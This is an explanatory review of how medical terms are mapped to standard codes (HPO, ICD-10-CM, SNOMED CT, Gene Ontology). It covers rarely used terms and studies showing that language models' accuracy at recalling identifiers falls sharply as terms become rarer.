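# Language models in clinical coding and phenotype normalisation: reliability and the problem of rarely used terms

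## How medical terms are turned into standard codes

Clinical coding translates what clinicians write about a patient into codes from a standard list, so that computers can search, count and compare records and insurers can pay for care. Hospitals mostly code diagnoses. Laboratories and researchers who work on genetic disease also code phenotypes, the observable features of a patient, such as a tremor or an unusually small jaw. Normalisation maps a phrase in free text to one standard concept and its code. For example, giving "ataxic" in one note and "ataxia" in another the same code lets a computer count them together.

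People have long turned medical terms into standard codes by hand, with help from rule-based software, and many still do. Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now do part of this work. Up to 80% of the information in electronic health records is in free text such as discharge summaries and radiology reports, according to *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025). Language models read such text well but are much less dependable at producing the code, especially for rarely used terms.

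### From "ataxic" to HP:0001251

Hier and colleagues break normalisation into five steps and follow one sentence through them: "The patient was ataxic." (Ataxia is a loss of coordination in movement.)

1. Find the phrase that matters. "The patient was" holds nothing to code.
2. Extract it. The result is "ataxic", the *mention*: the stretch of text that refers to a medical concept.
3. Choose the vocabulary. Ataxia is a feature of a patient, so the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) fits.
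4. Match the mention to the vocabulary's standard term, which is the noun "Ataxia".
5. Attach the *identifier*, or code, that stands for this term: HP:0001251.

The first four steps require some understanding of language and medicine, but the fifth requires only looking up the code or having memorised it. A neurologist who has treated ataxia for thirty years cannot work out its code, 0001251, from that experience. Hier and colleagues consider this last step particularly prone to failure, and they complain that published scores usually cover the whole process and so don't show which step failed.

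Real text is harder to code than the example. A note may rule out ataxia or report it in the patient's brother, and one phrase may need two codes. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on 200 full-length medical articles with 15,193 phenotype mentions, where annotators also marked 435 negated findings and 212 composite ones. The code also depends on the choice in step three. In ICD-10-CM, the American diagnosis vocabulary, the same ataxic patient would get R27.0.

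### The vocabularies

HPO covers the abnormalities that occur in human disease, mainly in rare and inherited disorders. It is an ontology, meaning a vocabulary that also records how its concepts relate. Every term below the root has at least one broader parent. The release of 23 June 2026 contains 19,836 concepts with 44,814 labels and synonyms, according to *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Seven months earlier it had 19,414 concepts, according to *A Phenotypic Paradigm for Cerebral Palsy Genetics*, which also reports that 8,534 rare diseases have an HPO profile, a list of the disease's features. A large share of HPO terms appear in no disease profile. Clinical geneticists describe a patient in HPO terms, and software then looks for the profiles that fit best. HPO is also used to discover disease genes and analyse patient cohorts, according to the HPO team's own account,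 *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024*.

Hospitals, insurers and statistical offices around the world use the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The United States has a more detailed version of the tenth revision, ICD-10-CM, for diagnoses and reasons for visits in every health care setting. Federal law requires coders to follow its official rules, currently the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) publishes jointly with another federal body, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The edition in force since 1 October 2026 has 74,879 billable codes, according to *FY2027 ICD-10-CM*, a count of the official file by the vendor HCC Buddy. The list changes every year, so a code that was correct in September may be invalid in October. *ICD-10-CM code set for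 fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists, reports 190 new codes and 30 deletions in this edition.

SNOMED CT is designed for coding clinical records. It has codes for findings and disorders, as well as for concepts such as body sites and points in time. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) describes it as providing "a common language" for indexing, storing, retrieving and aggregating clinical data. The organisation has 54 Members, which are government agencies or government-endorsed bodies, and its *Members* page reports more than 50,000 licences to other users. The US National Library of Medicine's *US Edition* (2026) links over 142,000 SNOMED CT concepts to ICD-10-CM. That is nearly twice the number of billable ICD-10-CM codes, so many concepts must share a code, and detail is lost when records are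 coded for billing.

Genetics has vocabularies for diseases that are separate from those for features. OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man) is a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, Orphanet is a European reference for rare diseases, and MONDO combines such sources so that each disease has one entry. Marfan syndrome, for instance, is 154700 in OMIM, ORPHA:558 in Orphanet and MONDO:0007947 in MONDO. HPO's disease profiles draw on OMIM, Orphanet and a third database, DECIPHER, according to *Cell type-specific contextualisation of the human phenome*. Work on rare disease often needs both kinds of vocabulary. Ghasemnejad, Argha and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification*, rated the severity of HPO features and then applied the ratings to diseases and genes. Their table of gene–disease pairs, most of which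 come from MONDO, covers 7,639 diseases.

The Gene Ontology (GO) describes what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. It is not a clinical vocabulary, but studies of language models often use it for comparison. It had 38,560 terms according to Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026).

### What the digits mean

An HPO code consists of the letters HP, a colon and seven digits that carry no meaning. HP:0001250 is seizure, and the next code, HP:0001251, is ataxia. Related terms can have codes that are far apart. Insomnia is HP:0100785 and poor sleep is HP:4000064, while their shared parent, sleep disturbance, is HP:0002360. HPO stores its hierarchy as separate links between terms, so it can't be reconstructed from the numbers. GO and SNOMED CT work the same way. SNOMED CT codes are plain numbers, such as 307159006 for "Pregnancy time period" (SNOMED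 International, *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications*, 2026).

The characters in an ICD-10-CM code partly show what the code means. Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* illustrates this with cholera. Codes A00 to B99 form the chapter on infectious diseases, A00 to A09 are intestinal infections, A00 is cholera, and A00.0 is cholera from one particular form of the bacterium. Characters four to six add details such as cause, site or severity. Some codes also need a seventh character, often to describe the encounter, and CMS and NCHS treat these codes as invalid without it. If such a code has fewer than six characters before the seventh is added, the coder fills the empty places with the letter X. The X in T36.0X1A, the code for accidental poisoning by penicillins at a first encounter, also reserves a place for future expansion.

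Two of the new codes for 2027 are C78.31, a secondary cancer of the larynx, and C78.32, a secondary cancer of the pharynx. An error in the last character here gives a neighbouring condition, whereas an error in the last digit of an HPO code can change ataxia to seizure.

Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, use the arbitrariness of these codes to test what models have memorised. Nothing in the words "kidney development" leads to GO:0001822, and the similar-sounding "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993, so a model that gives the right number must have met the pair in its training text. They include ICD-10 in the same test because its codes, too, are unrelated to their labels. This is true of A00 for cholera, but less true of the longer codes within a category, where someone who knows the category's code already knows most of the characters. Gene symbols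 are even less arbitrary. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, contrast arbitrary identifiers with symbols like TP53, which was designed to evoke the gene's full name, "tumor protein p53".

### Choosing a code and writing one

Much coding software before language models worked as a classifier. A classifier uses the text to compute a score for every code on a fixed list, then returns the code with the highest score or all codes above some threshold. It may well choose the wrong code, but it cannot return one that is missing from the list.

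A generative language model has no such list. It writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or only a few characters. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, given the question and everything it has written so far, and then adds one token. For ataxia a model might write "HP", ":", "000", "125" and "1" in turn, though the cuts vary from model to model. If the tokens are t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the complete code is a product:

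P(code | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

None of these factors involves a check against HPO. If the training text often placed "ataxia" beside its code, the correct digits will have high probabilities. If it did not, the model will usually still write seven digits. The format is easy to learn because it is the same for every term, whereas the number is different for each. The result looks like any other HPO code but may not exist in any release.

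The seven digits of an HPO identifier allow ten million combinations, of which HPO uses fewer than 20,000, or about one in 500. The codes in use are unevenly spread, however. Of the 18,988 HPO terms that Hier and colleagues examined, 34% have identifiers that begin with 000. That is roughly 6,500 codes in a block of 10,000 possible numbers, so a random wrong guess inside the block is more likely than not to match a real code for some other condition.

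Developers can avoid much of this with retrieval, in which software fetches candidate codes from the vocabulary and the model picks one. The task then resembles classification again. Without retrieval, the model has to recall a code from its training alone.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an expert reads a note and assigns five codes. A program reads the same note and returns four, three of which are among the expert's five. The program has three true positives (TP), one false positive (FP, a code it should not have given) and two false negatives (FN, codes it missed).

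- Precision is the share of assigned codes that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 3/4 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of right codes that the program found: TP / (TP + FN) = 3/5 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a program returned one of five correct codes and no incorrect ones, its precision would be 1.0 and its recall 0.2. The ordinary average would be 0.6, but F1 is 0.33. When every question has exactly one correct code and the program always gives exactly one answer, precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so studies of that kind report accuracy.

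Evaluators decide what counts as a true positive. Zhu and colleagues scored phenotype recognition in two ways. At the mention level, a program had to mark the exact stretch of text and give the right code. At the document level, only the set of distinct codes in each article mattered. If an article mentions ataxia ten times and a program catches it once, the program has nine misses at the mention level but none at the document level. Under both methods, reporting a negated finding as present counted as a false positive.

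Test designers also have to decide how to handle terms with more than one code. HPO keeps some older identifiers as alternatives for the same concept, and Song and colleagues accept any of them; 7,355 of their 13,390 test phrases have more than one acceptable answer. But these scores treat a close answer as simply wrong. For their phrase "lack of sleep features", the reference answer is insomnia, so the broader term "Sleep disturbance" would be marked wrong, just as "Seizure" would.

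### Three tasks that share a name

Papers on "coding" or "normalisation" may be about any of three tasks, and a score on one is a poor guide to the others.

Giving the code for an exact standard term involves only the fifth step. Hier and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B the official name of every HPO term in their set and asked them to return only its code. The models had no clinical text or wording to interpret. GPT-4o, working from memory, got 8.8% right, while a lookup table would get every answer right. The test measures well what a model has memorised, but it poorly estimates how a product with access to HPO would perform. Pericharla and colleagues, who use the same kind of test, acknowledge that lookup methods are more reliable for real work.

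Normalising free wording covers steps four and five. The program receives a phrase already extracted from its sentence and has to find the concept it refers to. The system of Song and colleagues retrieves 20 candidate concepts from HPO and has a language model, gpt-5.6-sol, rank them. It chose the right concept for 99.92% of phrases whose words matched a label or synonym exactly, and for 58.13% of phrases that shared no word with any label or synonym of the right concept. Since the program can look up the code number in the vocabulary, the hard part is recognising that "homocysteine that were persistently elevated" means hyperhomocystinemia and not the broader "Abnormal circulating homocysteine concentration".

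Coding a whole record takes all five steps for every relevant finding, and it also takes decisions that no single phrase can settle. One is whose finding it is. The 200 articles in the competition of Zhu and colleagues describe 506 patients, and the entrants found it harder to tie features to the right patient than to recognise them. (These were published articles, not hospital notes, but a family history in a hospital note poses the same problem.)

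ICD coding also has its own rules, so a program could match every phrase in the record to the right concept and still submit the wrong list of codes. CMS and NCHS tell coders to review the entire record to establish why the patient came and what the clinicians treated. The order of the codes matters. For dementia with Parkinson's disease, a Parkinson's code from category G20 must come before the dementia code, such as F02.80. Some codes cannot be used together, such as those for the congenital and acquired forms of the same condition. Where the classification joins two conditions with the word "with", coders must generally treat them as related even if the doctor never linked them, unless the record clearly states that they are unrelated.

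## Sparsely annotated and unused terms

HPO's curators read published descriptions of rare diseases and record which features each disease has. Each record, called an annotation, links one disease to one HPO term, and a term's *annotation count* is the number of annotations that use it. *A Phenotypic Paradigm for Cerebral Palsy Genetics* reports that HPO links cleft palate to 491 diseases, so its count is roughly 491. Thousands of other terms have a count below ten. An *unused term* is a valid term with a count of zero. Language models almost never recall the codes of unused terms correctly.

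The count is the number of diseases that list a feature, not the number of people who have it. In one group of 31 patients with Au-Kline syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, eight had a cleft palate. The syndrome adds one to the count for cleft palate, and would still add one if all 31 patients had it.

One disease can also add more than one annotation to a term, because HPO combines annotations from OMIM and Orphanet. Fanconi anemia, an inherited disorder of DNA repair, has 22 entries in OMIM for its genetic subgroups and one in Orphanet (Connelly, Laraway and colleagues, 2026, *A custom phenotypic profile for Fanconi anemia*). A feature listed under every entry would gain 23 annotations from what a clinician would call one disease.

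### Four meanings of "unused"

People who call a term unused may mean any of four things:

- No curated database uses the term to describe a disease. Its annotation count is zero.
- No published article prints the term's identifier.
- No clinician or coder has entered the term in a patient's record.
- The vocabulary's editors have retired the term. Its code may survive in old records and datasets, but nobody should assign it now.

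Studies of language models mostly use the first meaning, and sometimes the second as well. A term can be unused in one sense and common in another. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, searched PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles, for 18,800 HPO terms and their identifiers. Terms averaged 22,255 hits, while identifiers averaged one. Because usage is so uneven, most identifiers probably had no hits. Medical authors often write about these features but rarely include the identifiers.

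Gene symbols get far more hits than HPO identifiers because authors use them as words. Do and colleagues found a mean of 11,366 hits per symbol, about 10,000 times the figure for HPO identifiers, while Pericharla and colleagues found only about a 200-fold gap. Do and colleagues took their genes from the 4,000 most heavily annotated human proteins, which may explain part of the difference.

Patient records can diverge from disease descriptions too. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN) is an American research programme for patients with undiagnosed illnesses. Its earlier data-entry forms often came pre-filled with HPO terms about pregnancy and birth, so these terms are frequent in participants' records whether or not they matter clinically. *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* removed them as noise because they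 seldom describe the patient's genetic disorder. Anyone who measured usage from UDN records alone would have ranked these terms as important because the forms were pre-filled with them.

Studies of language models rely on two measures: an HPO term's annotation count and the number of PubMed Central hits for its identifier. These agree only in part. Hier and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.56 between them, so either count accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other.

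### How many HPO terms are unused

Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) give the most detailed count in *When Less Is Not More*. They downloaded HPO and its annotation file, which contained 268,776 annotations of 12,655 diseases, and sorted the terms as follows.

| Set of HPO terms | Number |
|---|---|
| All terms in the download | 22,879 |
| Obsolete (retired) terms | 3,891 |
| Valid terms | 18,988 |
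| Valid terms under "Phenotypic abnormality" | 18,353 |
| Used in at least one annotation | 11,225 |
| Unused | 7,128 |

The figure of 12,655 diseases is the sum of 8,399 OMIM entries and 4,256 Orphanet entries, so it counts many diseases twice. The number of distinct diseases is probably closer to the 8,534 that have an HPO profile in the more recent count.

Of the 18,353 terms under "Phenotypic abnormality", the branch of HPO that holds the features themselves, 11,225 are used and 7,128 (38.8%) are not. A year later Hier and colleagues reported that 40.4% of terms were unused, but they counted all 18,988 valid terms, including 635 from outside the branch for matters such as how a disease is inherited. Their percentage amounts to about 7,670 unused terms, some 540 more than the earlier count, apparently because most of the 635 added terms are unused. The annotation file had also grown slightly,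 to 272,060 entries. The two percentages therefore describe nearly the same situation, and the small rise is no sign that HPO is falling into disuse.

Retired terms belong in neither the count of unused terms nor the total. If they were included, about half of the 22,879 terms in the download would count as unused.

HPO has grown since then. Song and colleagues counted 19,836 concepts in the June release, about 850 more than the total used to calculate the 40.4%. Ontobee's *Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO)* dates the latest release to 1 September 2026 and lists 32,772 classes, but these include terms imported from other ontologies, so the June count is a better denominator.

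For comparison, the 2025 study examined the cellular-component branch of the Gene Ontology, whose terms name parts of the cell and protein complexes. Of the branch's 4,023 terms, 54.4% were unused, meaning that no entry in the curated part of UniProtKB, a protein database, was annotated with them. Yet the average term in the branch had 209.4 annotations, compared with 14.1 for HPO. The average is a poor measure of coverage because a few terms can evidently have very many annotations while more than half have none.

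Hier and colleagues call regions of sparsely annotated or unused terms "ontology deserts". Their figures count individual terms but do not measure whether the unused ones lie close together in the hierarchy, although the name suggests that they do.

### Zipf's law

The linguist George Zipf observed that a few words in any language do most of the work and that most words are rare. If one ranks words by how often people use them, with the most common at rank 1, the frequency f of the word at rank r is roughly

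f(r) = C / r^s

where C is a constant and s is close to 1 for ordinary text. The second word then occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log f = log C − s × log r, so researchers test for the pattern by plotting log frequency against log rank. Gene Ontology annotations typically follow Zipf's law, according to *Statistical mechanics of ontology based annotations* (2016).

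For the 11,225 used HPO terms, Hier and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of −1.4 and an intercept of 5.9. Its R² was 0.93, meaning that the line accounts for 93% of the variation in log frequency. The slope is steeper than in Zipf's original pattern: when the rank grows tenfold, the annotation count falls by a factor of about 25 (10^1.4) instead of 10. If the logarithms are base 10, as in the group's later paper, the line gives these values:

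- rank 1,000: about 50 annotations
- rank 5,600, the middle of the list: four or five
- rank 10,000: two

The mean number of annotations per used term is 24 (268,776 / 11,225), about five times the median. A typical HPO term that curators use is therefore still sparsely annotated.

The line overestimates the counts of the most common terms. It gives the first term almost 800,000 annotations, about three times as many as the whole file contains. The authors note that the three most frequent terms, "global developmental delay", "seizure" and "intellectual disability", fall below the line, but the overestimate must extend beyond those three. With the rounded coefficients, the line's values from rank 100 to the end already add up to about 268,000, which would leave almost nothing for the hundred most common terms. R² can still be high because the line fits the rare terms fairly well, and they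 make up nearly all the points that determine the fit.

Unused terms are missing from the fit because zero has no logarithm. In the 2025 study, Hier and colleagues avoided this problem by adding 0.1 to every count before plotting, which places the unused terms in a band along the bottom of the graph.

Zipf also noticed that common words tend to be short. In HPO, too, single-word terms have the highest annotation counts on average, and the counts fall as names get longer.

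### Use in patient records

Doctors use HPO unevenly as well. In *Refining Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to enable better phenotype-genotype integration*, Madenidou, Rice and colleagues (2026) coded the features of 111 British patients with lupus and related autoimmune diseases. The median patient had 13 terms, but the whole group had only 132 different terms, less than 1% of HPO. Of these, 23 occurred only once, and the most common occurred in 92 patients.

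Genetic testing shows a similar pattern. Doctors often list a patient's features in HPO terms when they request exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of the genome. In the cohort of *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical exome sequencing*, "Abnormal facial shape" and "Global developmental delay" each appeared in about 400 cases, while "Patent ductus arteriosus" (a blood vessel near the heart that has failed to close after birth) appeared in 48.

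The terms needed to describe a group of patients depend on who the patients are. A rheumatology clinic has little reason to record malformed fingers, while a children's genetics clinic may do so every day. A term that is absent from one hospital's records, or from one test set, may therefore be routine elsewhere. According to *Generative Models and Sentence Transformers*, the organisers of BioCreative VIII, a text-mining competition, gave entrants a dictionary of about 17,000 HPO terms and a list of 5,000 that did not occur in the competition's texts. The list helps entrants narrow the choice of terms for that competition, but applying it to another set of notes would be risky.

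Patient records are the natural place to measure how often ICD and SNOMED CT terms are used, because hospitals assign these codes to patients and neither system has a central file of disease profiles like HPO's annotations. The HPO percentages therefore can't be applied to either system. Do and colleagues considered extending their analysis to SNOMED CT but noted that the computation would be difficult with over 350,000 concepts.

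Both vocabularies must contain many rare codes because they divide medicine so finely. ICD-10-CM, for instance, divides penicillin poisoning by type of visit and by whether the poisoning was accidental. SNOMED CT is finer still, which leaves fewer records for each code. Codes can also be rare because they are new. No hospital dataset that ends before October 2026 can contain a correct use of a code new in the 2027 edition of ICD-10-CM, such as C78.31.

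### Why terms go unused

Some HPO terms exist mainly to group others, such as the 23 broad categories directly below "Phenotypic abnormality". One of these is "Abnormality of the eye". A curator who knows that a disease causes cataracts will choose "Cataract", and software can infer from the hierarchy that the disease affects the eye. The broad term may therefore have few direct annotations even when the terms below it have thousands. Annotation counts like those Hier and colleagues use include only direct annotations.

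Grouping cannot explain all the unused terms. In HPO, 69.3% of terms are leaves, which have no narrower terms below them. Only the other 5,830 or so terms can group anything, but 7,670 terms are unused. Even if every grouping term were unused, at least 1,840 leaves would be unused too. The true number must be higher, because some terms with narrower terms below them, such as "Seizure", are among the most used in HPO. In the cellular-component branch of the Gene Ontology, the same calculation gives at least 1,340 unused leaves, about 61% of the branch's unused terms.

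Leaf terms tend to go unused because they are so specific. HPO has at least 34 terms for forms of syndactyly, the fusion of fingers or toes (Murphy, Schilder and Skene, 2026, *Using GPT-4 to annotate the severity of all phenotypic abnormalities*). If a case report records only that a child had syndactyly, the curator cannot tell which form it was and must use the general term.

Editors also create narrow terms on purpose. In the comparable Mammalian Phenotype Ontology, which describes mice and other laboratory animals, curators periodically review every term with 30 or more direct annotations and look for narrower terms to split off, according to *Expanding and refining the Mammalian Phenotype Ontology to enhance disease model discovery*. That ontology grew from 11,464 terms in January 2017 to 14,318 in March 2025.

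A new term starts with no disease annotations unless its creator adds one immediately. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* reports 2,239 new terms since the team's previous report. Some terms arrive in large batches. In 2019, a European group of eye specialists agreed on 1,106 terms for HPO. When a new term covers part of an old term's meaning, someone has to recheck the diseases that curators have already described and move the affected annotations. Test sets can become outdated in the same way. *AutoPCR* describes one, coded with the September 2019 HPO release, in which five mentions of "thin corpus callosum" (a thin bridge between the halves of the brain) carry the code for "Hypoplasia of the corpus callosum". That code is no longer the expected answer under the February 2024 release.

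HPO relies largely on manual curation by experts, which is slow. Murphy and colleagues give this as the reason fewer than 1% of terms carry details such as severity or time course. Lists of a disease's features can also differ greatly depending on who compiles them. For Fanconi anemia, OMIM and Orphanet together list 285 HPO terms, but only 36 appear in both. Connelly and colleagues built a third profile from the Fanconi Cancer Foundation's care guidelines, using a language model to extract terms and people to check them. Of its 264 terms, 161 were in neither database.

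Madenidou and colleagues found similar gaps for autoimmune diseases. HPO's entry for "Scleroderma", a hardening of the skin, listed porphyria and Werner's syndrome among the associated diseases but left out systemic sclerosis, the autoimmune disease best known for it. "Pulmonary embolism" had no link to antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder. HPO had no term for some features, such as the anti-chromatin antibodies found in 37 of the 111 patients. The group sent its corrections to HPO in November 2025.

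A low annotation count is therefore weak evidence that a feature is medically rare, because curators may not have made the link yet. The Fanconi and autoimmune studies do not show how often this happens among terms with no annotations, since a term missing one link usually has others. Neither paper by Hier and colleagues divides the unused terms by cause, so the share that better curation could bring into use is unknown.

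## How accuracy falls as terms become rarer

Three studies have tested how well language models recall codes from memory across all or much of a vocabulary. In each, researchers gave the models a term's official name and asked for its code. Accuracy was high only for the most common terms in all three studies. Overall accuracy differed widely between them, partly because they tested different vocabularies and did not all include unused terms.

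### Frequency on the web

Bombieri and colleagues tested EleutherAI's open model Pythia-12B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models for the codes of all 42,854 concepts in the Gene Ontology and all 15,543 in Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy. They used only the 11,494 of ICD-10's 73,201 codes that have at most four characters, mainly to save money.

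The researchers estimated how often each code might have appeared in the models' training data by searching Google for pages that contain both the concept's name and its code. They then sorted the concepts into 50 buckets by number of hits, from the rarest to those with tens of thousands, and calculated each model's average accuracy in each bucket. The rank correlation in the table compares the buckets' order by frequency with their order by accuracy. A value of 1 means that accuracy rises with every step up in frequency, and 0 means that it has no consistent tendency to rise or fall.

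| Model | Uberon accuracy | Gene Ontology accuracy | Gene Ontology rank correlation | ICD-10 accuracy | ICD-10 rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.850 | 0.6% | 0.692 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.03% | 1.4% | 0.924 | 6.5% | 0.901 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 6.1% | 0.993 | 24.9% | 0.933 |
| GPT-4 | 1.3% | 12.7% | 0.982 | 37.5% | 0.919 |

The researchers did not calculate correlations for Uberon because the models got too few of its codes right for the analysis to be worthwhile. GPT-4, the best of the four, got about 200 of the 15,543 right. In some of the most common Gene Ontology buckets, GPT-4 got every code right, and in some ICD-10 buckets it got more than 80% right. These buckets hold far fewer concepts than the rare ones, so they do little to raise the overall score. GPT-3.5 got none of 20 Gene Ontology terms from the rarest bucket right, even when the researchers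 changed the language of the question or made the model's answers more random.

The correlations are so high partly because they are calculated from averages over buckets of similarly common codes. A model may have memorised one code in a bucket but not another that is equally common, and averaging removes this variation. A correlation of 0.98 therefore shows a very regular trend, but predicting from frequency alone whether GPT-4 had memorised a particular code could still often give the wrong answer.

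Web hits are also only a stand-in for training data, which OpenAI and Google do not publish. Pythia allows a partial check, because its training set included a lot of text from PubMed and PubMed Central. When Bombieri and colleagues counted name–code pairs on PubMed instead of the whole web, the correlation with Pythia's accuracy on the Gene Ontology was 0.865, close to the 0.850 with web hits. Of the 15,543 Uberon codes, 15,494 did not appear on PubMed, which fits Pythia's score of zero.

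They also ran a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series of values helps to predict another. It was significant for all four models on the Gene Ontology but only for Pythia on ICD-10. The test is designed for time series, and a ranking of buckets is not one, so the result adds little to the correlations.

GPT-4 would probably score lower than 37.5% on ICD-10 as a whole. The study left out longer codes, which stand for more specific conditions and are likely to appear on fewer web pages.

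### Used HPO terms

In a 2024 study, Hier and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the codes of the 11,225 HPO terms that curators had used at least once. It got 1,476 right, or 13.1%. They ranked the terms by annotation count and divided them into eight bins of about 1,400. Most of the correct answers were in the top bin, so accuracy there must have been above 50%. After the second bin, accuracy was below 20%.

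The Zipf line that the group fitted to these terms gives a rough lower limit of about 30 annotations for the top bin and about 12 for the second. GPT-4o therefore usually got the code wrong even for a term with ten annotations, which is more than most HPO terms have.

GPT-4o also did better on one-word names than on long ones. Since short names have higher annotation counts, frequency alone might have explained the difference. Hier and colleagues therefore compared names of different lengths within each frequency bin, and found that length made a difference only in the two bins with the most common terms. In the other bins, GPT-4o did badly whether the name had one word or five.

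They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns the values of several predictors into a probability. Here p is the probability that GPT-4o gives the right code:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.10 + 3.17 × frequency − 0.35 × length

Both predictors are measured in standard deviations from their mean. For a term of average frequency and length, the formula gives p = 11%. One standard deviation of extra length lowers this to 8%, while one standard deviation of extra frequency raises it to 74%. Few terms are that far above the mean frequency, however, because a handful of extremely common terms make the standard deviation large.

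The formula correctly predicted success or failure for 91% of the terms, but predicting failure every time would have been correct for 87%. The formula identified only 40% of the 1,476 codes that GPT-4o knew.

### Frequency of the name and frequency of the code

The same three researchers later rewrote the paper under a new title, with Do as first author, so the two versions are best treated as one study. In the later version, Do and colleagues tested GPT-4 and measured frequency by the number of PubMed Central hits for each identifier. They added terms for parts of the cell from the Gene Ontology and human proteins from UniProtKB. For each protein, they asked for the gene symbol and the accession number, which is UniProtKB's arbitrary code.

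| Requested code | Names tested | Right | Accuracy | Mean hits per identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO identifier | 18,800 | 1,504 | 8% | 1 |
| Gene Ontology identifier | 1,839 | 599 | 33% | 17 |
| UniProtKB accession number | 3,979 | 1,830 | 46% | 29 |
| Gene symbol | 3,974 | 3,775 | 95% | 11,366 |

(The paper also prints 67% for the Gene Ontology and 53% for accession numbers as "baseline accuracy". These don't match its own counts of correct answers and appear to be the shares that GPT-4 got wrong.)

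Accuracy rises with the mean number of hits from one row to the next, and with the number of hits per term within each of the first three rows. When the researchers divided the HPO terms into 20 bins by identifier hits, GPT-4 was accurate only in the top bin, which holds about 940 terms. Accuracy declined more steadily in the Gene Ontology. But for gene symbols, accuracy did not correlate with hits. Even the rarest symbols tested averaged more than 100 hits, and GPT-4 got over 80% of them right.

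Do and colleagues also checked whether the frequency of a term's name predicts accuracy. For HPO, correct answers had a correlation of 0.03 with hits for the name and 0.33 with hits for the identifier. A condition that doctors write about constantly can therefore be as hard for GPT-4 to code as an obscure one if its code rarely appears in print. A clinician's sense of which conditions are common is thus a poor guide to which codes a model will get right.

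The correlation of 0.33 is far below those reported by Bombieri and colleagues because it compares individual terms, each of which GPT-4 got either right or wrong. Identifier hits still help predict which codes GPT-4 will get right. A regression on the hits predicted that it would give the correct codes for 462 HPO terms, and it did so for 57% of them, compared with 7% of the other 18,338. However, the other terms accounted for more than 80% of the correct answers because there were so many of them. GPT-4 presumably learned many of these codes from sources outside PubMed Central.

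### The whole of HPO

The 2024 test of GPT-4o left out the unused terms. In 2025 Hier and colleagues included them and asked two models for the codes of all 18,988 valid HPO terms. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, got 9.3% right and GPT-4o got 8.8%. For the 4,023 terms in the cellular-component branch of the Gene Ontology, Llama got 16.7% right and GPT-4o got 17.8%. The models got only 0.3% of the unused terms right in HPO and 0.4% in the Gene Ontology.

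These percentages allow only a rough estimate of how GPT-4o's errors divide between used and unused HPO terms, because they are rounded and the paper does not link the 0.3% to a specific model.

| HPO terms | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | about 11,320 | about 1,650 | about 9,670 | about 15% |
| Unused | about 7,670 | about 23 | about 7,650 | 0.3% |
| All | 18,988 | about 1,670 | about 17,320 | 8.8% |

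Unused terms thus account for about 44% of GPT-4o's errors. They lower the overall score but are not the main reason it is low, because GPT-4o would still have got about 85% of the codes wrong without them. The estimated 15% accuracy for used terms is close to the 13.1% the group measured directly a year earlier.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o scored about 39% on the roughly 1,830 used terms in the cellular-component branch, and about two thirds of its errors were on unused terms. The gap between the two vocabularies is therefore wider among used terms (15% for HPO against 39% for the Gene Ontology) than overall (8.8% against 17.8%). In the later version of the 2024 study, GPT-4 scored 33% on Gene Ontology terms, well above 17.8%, probably because the researchers had left out the unused terms. That test had 1,839 terms, almost exactly the number of used ones.

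Hier and colleagues next examined which properties of a term predict a correct answer. They chose nine:

- the number of PubMed Central hits for the term's name
- the number of PubMed Central hits for its identifier
- its annotation count
- whether that count is zero
- the length of its name in characters
- whether the identifier begins with 000
- how varied the characters in the identifier are
- whether the term is a leaf
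- its depth in the hierarchy

They put all nine into a logistic regression, separately for each model and each vocabulary. For HPO, a high annotation count and an identifier beginning with 000 raised the predicted chance of success most, and an annotation count of zero lowered it most. The effect of the 000 prefix probably reflects how models split codes into tokens. For the Gene Ontology, identifier hits and annotation count had the largest effects. Name length, depth and leaf status mattered much less for both vocabularies, so the models' trouble with rare terms does not seem to come from long names or a position deep in the hierarchy.

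The regression can't show cleanly whether annotations or identifier hits matter more, because the two overlap. Both are also only stand-ins for how often the name and the code appeared together in the model's training data.

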